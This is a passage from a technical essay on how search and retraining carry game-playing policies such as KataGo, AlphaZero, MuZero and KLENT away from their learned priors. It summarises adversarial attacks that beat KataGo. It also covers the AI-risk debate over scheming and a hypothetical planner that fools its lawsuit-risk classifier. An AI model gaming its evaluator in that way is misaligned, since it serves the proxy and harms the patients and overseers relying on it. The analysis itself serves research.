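Attacks are a harsher test than ordinary games because an opponent can look for positions where the policy is wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) measured how often the passing and ring attacks beat KataGo at different search lengths. The bracketed figures are for a version of the passing attack that simulated KataGo's search exactly.

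| KataGo's visits per move | Passing attack wins | Ring attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% (88%) | – |
| 16 | (8%) | – |
| 32 or more | about 0% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

The contrast slightly favors the ring attack, because its program trained against searches of up to 131,072 visits, while the passing attack's program trained only against KataGo without search. With the same training, a passing attack might have kept working against somewhat more search.

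KataGo's policy and value networks were both wrong in the passing attack. In 250 test games without search, the policy network chose the fatal pass 247 times. After KataGo's last move, the value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. Search helps because two passes in a row end the game, so the exact score replaces the value network's estimate. Once the search tries the opponent's pass, the Q-value of KataGo's pass drops sharply, and even a very high prior can't keep that pass the most visited move for long.

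Search doesn't correct KataGo's mistakes against the ring attack as quickly. For most of the game, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each that it could still have won, and searched those positions with more visits. The search ranked a correct move first in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

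A low prior on the saving move can hardly explain a failure after a billion visits. With $c = 1.25$ and a shortfall of 0.1, even a move with a prior of 0.001% gets its first visit after about 64 million visits. The search had almost certainly tried the saving moves but found no advantage in them, because it failed to detect that the ring was in danger.

The prior may have hidden the danger, though. In the games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits, the capture came about eight moves after its last chance to save the ring, compared with about six in games with much less search. If the policy treats the ring as safe, it may give all of the attacker's capturing moves low priors. The search would then need many visits before trying each one, and the number needed to reach the capture multiplies with each move. This is an inference from how PUCT works, and the win rates can't establish it.

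There is some direct evidence that the policy was also at fault. KataGo's developer David Wu, in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, describes checking by hand the policy and value predictions of Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo. All three programs badly misjudged positions with large rings. When KataGo began some of its training games from such positions, both its policy and value predictions changed dramatically within two months.

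Wu suspects a shared cause in how KataGo's network counts liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A group is captured when it has no liberties left. The network may count them by passing totals from stone to stone, which works for a branching group but counts the same liberties repeatedly around a ring. Breaking the ring while leaving the rest of the fight intact makes the misjudgement disappear. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a ring and on a nearly identical position without one. They found that it diverged in a few channels at the 26th layer, which the policy and value outputs share.

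That explanation may depend too much on the type of network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a professional-level program that uses a vision transformer, which can also pass information directly between points that aren't neighbours. Ring attacks beat it as well.

Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo for nine rounds against successive ring attacks. After each round, the policy with little or no search often still lost to the attack it had just trained against, but 16 visits were usually enough to win. The value network had apparently learned enough for a short search to override the policy. KataGo was vulnerable again to new variants of the attack, one of which won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits.

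Another attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board then forbids it to recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became less effective with longer searches. The search applies this rule, but that helps only if it follows the line far enough to reach the forbidden recapture.

### A prior that is out of date

A prior can also become wrong when the task changes after training. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a gap near one end, and then moved the gaps. The search used an exact model of the new maze, but the policy and value networks had learned the old one.

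When Tamassia and Böhmer replaced PUCT with UCT, which ignores the policy, results improved in some mazes where only one gap had moved. They were still far below those of a search with three other changes:

- **No exploration bonus.** The search sets $c$ to zero, which also removes the prior, and follows the highest Q-value.
- **A tree that carries over.** After each real step, the agent keeps the relevant part of its tree instead of starting again.
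- **No loops.** The search deletes any action that returns to a position already visited on the same path.

The combined method did better than both baselines in every changed maze. Its lead was largest when both gaps had moved to the opposite ends, which made the old route entirely wrong. There, ordinary AlphaZero hardly improved even with a fairly large search budget, while the new method found a nearly optimal route with a small one. Each result is an average over ten trained agents, with ten test runs each.

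Following an outdated value network more greedily can help the agent find a way round a new obstacle, if the search can't repeat a position. When the agent walks into a wall where there used to be a gap, it stays where it is, and the value network still gives that position a high value. Each wasted step lowers the estimate by only 5%, the discount for reaching the goal later, so a wide search spends many passes on these steps without learning much. A greedy search with this restriction has to move on, and it soon gets deep enough to find another route.

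Blocking loops was by far the most important change. Without it, the return fell close to zero in both reversed mazes at every search budget. Restoring a large exploration bonus without a prior did less damage, and mainly at small budgets. So even where the prior was plainly out of date, removing it was not enough, because the value network was out of date too. The agents had only four actions, though, and an outdated prior could do more harm in a game with hundreds of legal moves.

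### Devices that loosen the prior

Developers can make the search explore unlikely moves more often in several ways. All of them leave fewer simulations for the moves the policy favours, and some also expose the search to more evaluation errors.

**Root noise.** During training, AlphaZero replaces each prior at the root with

$$P'(a) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,P(a) + \varepsilon\,\eta(a),$$

where $\eta$ is a random distribution over the legal moves and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. In Go, AlphaZero draws $\eta$ so that a few moves get most of the noise. On an empty board, the chance that noise alone raises a particular move's prior to 1.5% is about 1 in 80. That is roughly the prior a move needs for one visit in an 800-pass search if the program assumes that untried moves lose. Over millions of training games, most plausible first moves will get their turn.

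Because a quarter of the prior is random noise, the search wastes simulations on bad moves. Those visits enter the training target, so the policy learns to give bad moves some probability. The noise applies only at the root, so it doesn't help the search find an unlikely reply like Lee's move 78 before the opponent plays it.

**Forced playouts with target pruning.** A single visit from root noise is often too little to reveal a move's strength. In training, KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that has received at least one visit a minimum of

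$$\sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

visits, where $N$ is the number of visits to the root and $P(a)$ includes the noise. A move with a prior of 1% gets at least 4 visits in an 800-pass search. Ordinary PUCT would give it 2 if it looked 0.1 worse than the favourite. Because the minimum grows only with the square root of $N$, it takes a shrinking share of longer searches.

KataGo prunes these extra visits afterwards to keep them out of the policy's training. It subtracts up to the number of forced visits from every move except the most visited one, stopping before the lower count would make PUCT prefer that move to the most visited one. It then drops any move left with a single visit. This removes bad moves from the training target without taking visits from moves that turned out well.

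Forced visits to ten moves with a prior of 1% each would still use 40 of the 800 passes. Pruning removes the forced visits to a sacrifice whose point becomes clear only on the tenth visit, just as it does for a bad move, so the policy learns nothing in favour of the sacrifice.

**Occasional random exploration.** A search could also ignore the prior occasionally, for example by picking a legal move at random 5% of the time at every position. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, each move then gets a random visit about once in 700 passes through the position, however low its prior. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, it gets one about once in 5,000. Unlike root noise, this works at every depth, so it can uncover an opponent's low-prior reply.

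Random choices inside the search also do more harm as depth increases. About 40% of ten-move lines would contain at least one, and every resulting blunder would affect the average values of the positions above it in the tree. KataGo instead adds randomness outside the search. In a small share of its training games, it picks a few legal moves at random early on, plays the one its network rates highest, and continues normally. This gives the networks some unusual positions to train on without making the search less selective.

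Leela Chess Zero raises every prior to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which flattens the policy when the temperature $T$ is above 1. It does this at every position in the tree, in match play as well as training. With $T = 1.36$, close to the default in recent versions, a move with a prior of 1% against a single favourite rises to 3.3%, and one with 0.01% rises to about 0.11%. If the 0.01% move and the favourite look equally good, the search first tries the 0.01% move after under 900 visits instead of about 10,000.

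Flattening the prior can uncover a hidden winning move, but it can also make the program play a bad one, as the earlier toy case shows. There, an 800-pass search played a sound move because it never tried any of the odd moves, thirty in all, which shared 1% of the prior. With $T = 1.36$, their combined prior rises to about 6%, and the search begins to try them after about 480 visits. If the evaluator overrates one of them by 0.6 and the error persists in the positions beneath it, that move can become the most visited before the search reaches 700 visits.

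## How far more search and retraining carry play from the prior

Play can move away from the prior in two ways. A program can search longer before each move, which weakens the penalty for leaving the prior as visits accumulate but does not change the prior itself. Its developers can also train the policy network on the results of its searches, which changes the prior that later searches start from.

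### Small steps that compound

Suppose a good move starts with a prior of 1%, and each round of search and training triples its probability. The KL divergence in the table is calculated with all the other moves combined into one.

| Round | Move's share | KL(new, previous round) | KL(new, original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
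| 4 | 81% | 0.63 | 3.25 |

The four steps add up to about 0.82 nats, but the final policy is 3.25 nats from the original. Limiting the KL divergence of each round therefore does little to limit how far the policy can move over several rounds.

A fifth tripling is impossible because the other moves hold only 19% of the share. Under PUCT, growth slows well before that. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, an 800-pass search with $c = 1.25$ gives the penalty a weight $\lambda$ of 0.042. Suppose one move is 0.028 better than all the others, which are equally good. If the visits match the target shares and the policy network learns them exactly, the better move's share goes from 1% to 2.8%, 7.4%, 17%, 31%, 48%, 63%, 75% and 84%.

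Those eight searches make 6,400 passes from the position, whereas a single search that kept the original 1% prior would need about 77,000 to give the move 84% of the visits. This comparison overstates the benefit of retraining, because a network learns from a huge number of positions and one position hardly changes it. But what the network learns carries over to similar positions in later games, while a search tree is useless once the game is over.

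### Speed and destination

If the Q-values stay fixed, each round of search and retraining raises the best move's probability, whatever its prior. The target formula $y(a) = \lambda P(a)/(\alpha - Q(a))$ multiplies each move's prior by $\lambda/(\alpha - Q(a))$. The average of these factors, weighted by the prior, is 1 because the target probabilities sum to 1. The move with the highest Q-value has the largest factor, which therefore exceeds 1 unless all the moves are equally good. Repeated rounds push that move's probability towards 100%.

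The reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(y, P)$, makes the accumulation easier to see. After $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,Q(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

which is what a single round would produce from the original prior with a penalty of $\lambda/k$. Ten rounds with a strong penalty are equivalent to one round with a tenth of it. A frozen anchor, like the one in language-model training, prevents this.

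When retraining updates the prior, a move's starting prior mainly affects how many rounds the change takes, and only modestly. A move that starts at 0.01% needs only about four more triplings to reach the same probability as one that starts at 1%. Within a single search, by contrast, dividing a move's prior by a hundred makes its first visit take at least a hundred times as long.

Repeated search and retraining took AlphaZero from random play to superhuman play. An untrained network spreads its probability fairly evenly, so in chess each move starts with a prior of around 3%. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished positions and score them exactly, so it can find better moves there even with a poor value network. Training then teaches the next policy network to predict those moves and the next value network to predict the game results, which helps the search a little earlier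 in the game. Repeating this process produces the strong priors that later confine the search.

The starting prior can affect the final policy in one way, by keeping search from visiting a move, whose share then cannot grow. If search rates untried moves as highly as the rest, an 800-pass search skips any move with a prior below about 0.125%, and training then lowers that prior further. Root noise occasionally gives such moves a chance of being visited. The network may also raise a move's prior after learning from similar positions, which it could not do if it stored each position separately.

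### What search adds during and after training

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much searching during training and searching afterwards each contribute to MuZero's performance. They trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes, and tested them on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Sokoban, two Atari games and three simulated control problems. On their scale, 0% is the score of a randomly initialised policy and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

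| Search for policy targets | Search to choose actions in training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step deep | no | no | 46.7% |
| full | no | no | 68.5% |
| one step deep | yes | no | 66.7% |
| full | yes | no | 90.3% |
| full | yes | yes | 100% |

Full search during training nearly doubled the median score, and search at test time added less than ten points. In training, search gave the policy better targets to learn from at each position, and it also chose better actions, which led the agent to more useful positions.

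By test time, the policy has already learned from the results of many earlier searches, so another search improves play less. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that search is weak. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself up. In both, search at test time helped a lot.

The individual searches didn't need to be deep either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the resulting policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. One would expect this if training accumulates the gains from many modest searches.

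Longer search at test time did little to improve scores. In the tasks other than Go, agents had trained with 10 to 50 search passes per move. With 625 passes at test time, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual search, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. Replacing the model with an exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. The simulator more than doubled the score in Ms. Pacman, but it also gave the agent information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts stop being edible.

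The clearest comparison between more search and retraining as ways to move play away from the prior comes from the unfamiliar mazes in the simplified version of Ms. Pacman. Search with the exact simulator helped agents there, especially those trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes, because more search could not make up for policy and value networks trained on different ones.

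These percentage scores are only indirect evidence of how far each use of search moved the policy, because they measure performance rather than KL divergence. An agent can improve a lot by changing a few decisive actions, or change many actions without improving.

### Changing the policy without look-ahead

If repeated small changes do most of the work, search may not be necessary for making them. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Board Games*, make such changes with KLENT, a method that trains without look-ahead and uses the KL penalty and spreading bonus described earlier. Given the network's current policy $\pi$ and its Q-values, the program chooses its training moves from an updated policy,

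$$\pi'(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a) + \beta \log \pi(a)}{w + \beta}\right),$$

and the network then learns to reproduce $\pi'$. Here $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi)$, and $w$ is the weight of the spreading bonus. Ota and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.03$ in every game, with results running from −1 to 1.

KLENT almost completely separates how fast the policy changes from where it settles. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, slows the change, and the spreading bonus, with weight $w$, determines the endpoint. Suppose one of two moves is 0.1 better than the other, the Q-values stay fixed, and the network learns each update exactly. The better move's share then rises from 1% to 5.9%, 20%, 43%, 64%, 77% and 84% in six updates, and settles at about 97%. The limiting odds are $\exp(0.1/w)$, which depend on neither $\beta$ nor the starting share.

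The penalty also makes the policy depend on earlier evaluations. With these settings, the newest Q-values have a weight of about 23% in the updated policy, the previous ones 18%, the ones before that 14%, and so on. If only the newest version of the network overrates a move, the error has less than a quarter of its full effect on the policy. An error that persists through many versions eventually has its full effect. So a moving prior can protect against errors that come and go during training, even though it doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

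Ota and colleagues removed the KL penalty, so that the policy depended only on the latest Q-values and the spreading bonus. The program then learned less well across the five games they tested, which they attribute to less stable learning. They did not measure how often it chose overrated moves, so the result is consistent with the memory explanation but does not confirm it.

Removing the spreading bonus also hurt performance in all five games. In Animal Shogi, a small version of shogi, the program's win rate against a reference opponent rose to 75% and then declined. Its policy had become almost deterministic. Even a policy that changes slowly can settle too early if nothing keeps some probability on other moves.

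With both terms in place, KLENT needed 75 million network evaluations to reach an average win rate of 50% against the reference opponents. Gumbel AlphaZero, which samples its root candidates from the policy, needed 300 million, partly because a search uses many evaluations on each training position while KLENT uses one. KLENT was clearly more efficient than the search-based programs in 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello, but only about as efficient in Animal Shogi and a small form of chess. In full-size Go, it learned at a rate comparable to AlphaZero's.

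KLENT moved far from its random starting policy without searching ahead in training, using only a learned evaluator and many limited updates to its policy. Ota and colleagues do not claim that it would end up stronger than AlphaZero with unlimited computing.

### The dispute over planning and priors

People arguing about AI risk have disagreed about whether planning can carry a policy arbitrarily far from its prior. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against the expectation that future AI systems will scheme, that is, deceive people about their aims while planning to gain power.

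Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planning system. A language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They compare the classifier to an update on the language model's prior over plans, and they deny that avoiding lawsuits is the system's real goal. If $N$ is enormous, they expect the system to pick plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

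This system uses best-of-n sampling, and its predicted failure is self-exploitation. The prior constrains the system tightly when it samples 16 plans, but only very loosely when it samples a billion. The example gives a reason to doubt that heavy optimisation would produce clever schemes, but it also shows how heavy optimisation can depart from ordinary behaviour.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the essay treated agents that plan with a model as a minor variation on agents that don't. Nora Belrose replied, "I just deny that they will update 'arbitrarily' far from the prior". She argued that because computation is costly, developers will run only as many simulations as they need for good performance.

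The writer Gwern Branwen agreed that an agent would run no more simulations than it needed, but argued that a capable agent will keep planning as long as doing so is worth the computation, and may end up far from its original policy. His examples were AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaZero's progress from random to superhuman play. As an extreme case, he cited Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts and no policy, which still converges on the best play if it runs long enough.

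For a single search, the formulas mostly support Belrose's view. With equal Q-values, each additional move with a 1% prior in a line multiplies the visits needed by a hundred, so a thousand times more computing extends the line by only one or two such moves. Branwen's extreme case is mathematically correct but has little practical relevance in a game the size of Go. KataGo still chose losing moves in some ring positions after a billion visits.

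One weakness in Belrose's argument is that a limited budget restricts which moves the search examines much more than it restricts the choice among them. Once the search has tried a clearly better move, that move can go from a prior of 0.01% to 91% of the visits. This is a departure of about 8 nats, close to the maximum possible for that move. Move 37 shows that a real search can make such a choice, but it was a single move at the root, so it is poor evidence that search can find long sequences of unlikely moves.

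One problem with Branwen's stopping rule is that an agent normally judges whether more search is worthwhile with the same evaluator that guides the search. When the search finds a line that the evaluator overrates, the estimated result rises, so the extra search seems to have helped even as play gets worse. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, longer searches often brought no benefit as measured by the true score. An agent that could see the true score would have stopped early in most of those tasks.

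Branwen's best example is AlphaZero's rise from random to superhuman play, but that took many rounds of search and retraining, not a single search. Belrose's point about the compute that simulations require applies to how far play can move in each round, not to the number of rounds. Her claim is therefore reasonable for a program whose networks are fixed, but wrong for one that keeps training on the results of its own searches.

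Another commenter suggested that theory might bound how far search moves play from the prior. The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas describes look-ahead search as roughly one step towards the optimal values by Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations. But a bound on how much the values change would not bound the change in policy. If two moves are valued at 0.50 and 0.51, raising the first by 0.02 can reverse the program's choice.

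Charlie Steiner, also writing in the thread, questioned the measure, since a planning agent might stay close to its prior by some mathematical standard while doing things that people would find radically new. KL divergence has a simple version of this problem because small departures add up over a game. If a program departs from its policy by an average of 0.1 nats on each of its 50 moves, its games as a whole are 5 nats from the policy's. One of its typical games would then be roughly 150 times less likely under the policy alone.

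### An evaluator that learns from the new play

The dispute is about how far play moves from the prior, but moving far is dangerous only if the evaluator is wrong about the positions the program reaches. In self-play, the evaluator also trains on games that include the new moves.

Suppose a move looks 0.1 better than the alternatives but is really 0.1 worse. The policy initially gives it a probability of 1%, and an apparent advantage of 0.1 triples its odds in one round of search and retraining. After each round, the program plays 1,000 games from the position, choosing the move with its probability under the new policy. Assume that the evaluator's initial estimate carries as much weight as 100 games, and that the results reflect the move's true value.

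| Round | Share, evaluator fixed | Share, evaluator retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 45% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 71% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 88% | 2.4% |

Retraining the policy while the evaluator stays fixed turns a small preference for a bad move into a near-certainty. If the evaluator is retrained too, the move's share peaks below 6%, because about 140 games are enough to show that the move is bad.

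The prior does not correct the error in this example. A program with no prior would play the mistaken move in all 1,000 games of the first round and discover the mistake sooner. With the prior, the program plays it in only about 250 games over six rounds before discovering the mistake, and most of the training data from those rounds covers other moves.

Most language-model training is closer to the column with the fixed evaluator, since the reward model usually stays frozen. If developers repeatedly reset the reference policy without also updating the reward model, the KL penalty would no longer limit the total departure, and nothing would correct the reward model's errors on the responses the policy had moved towards.

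Self-play can also fail to correct a bad move, because the program plays both sides and the move can keep winning if neither side finds the refutation. KataGo's misjudgement of large rings of stones, which survived years of self-play, may be an example.
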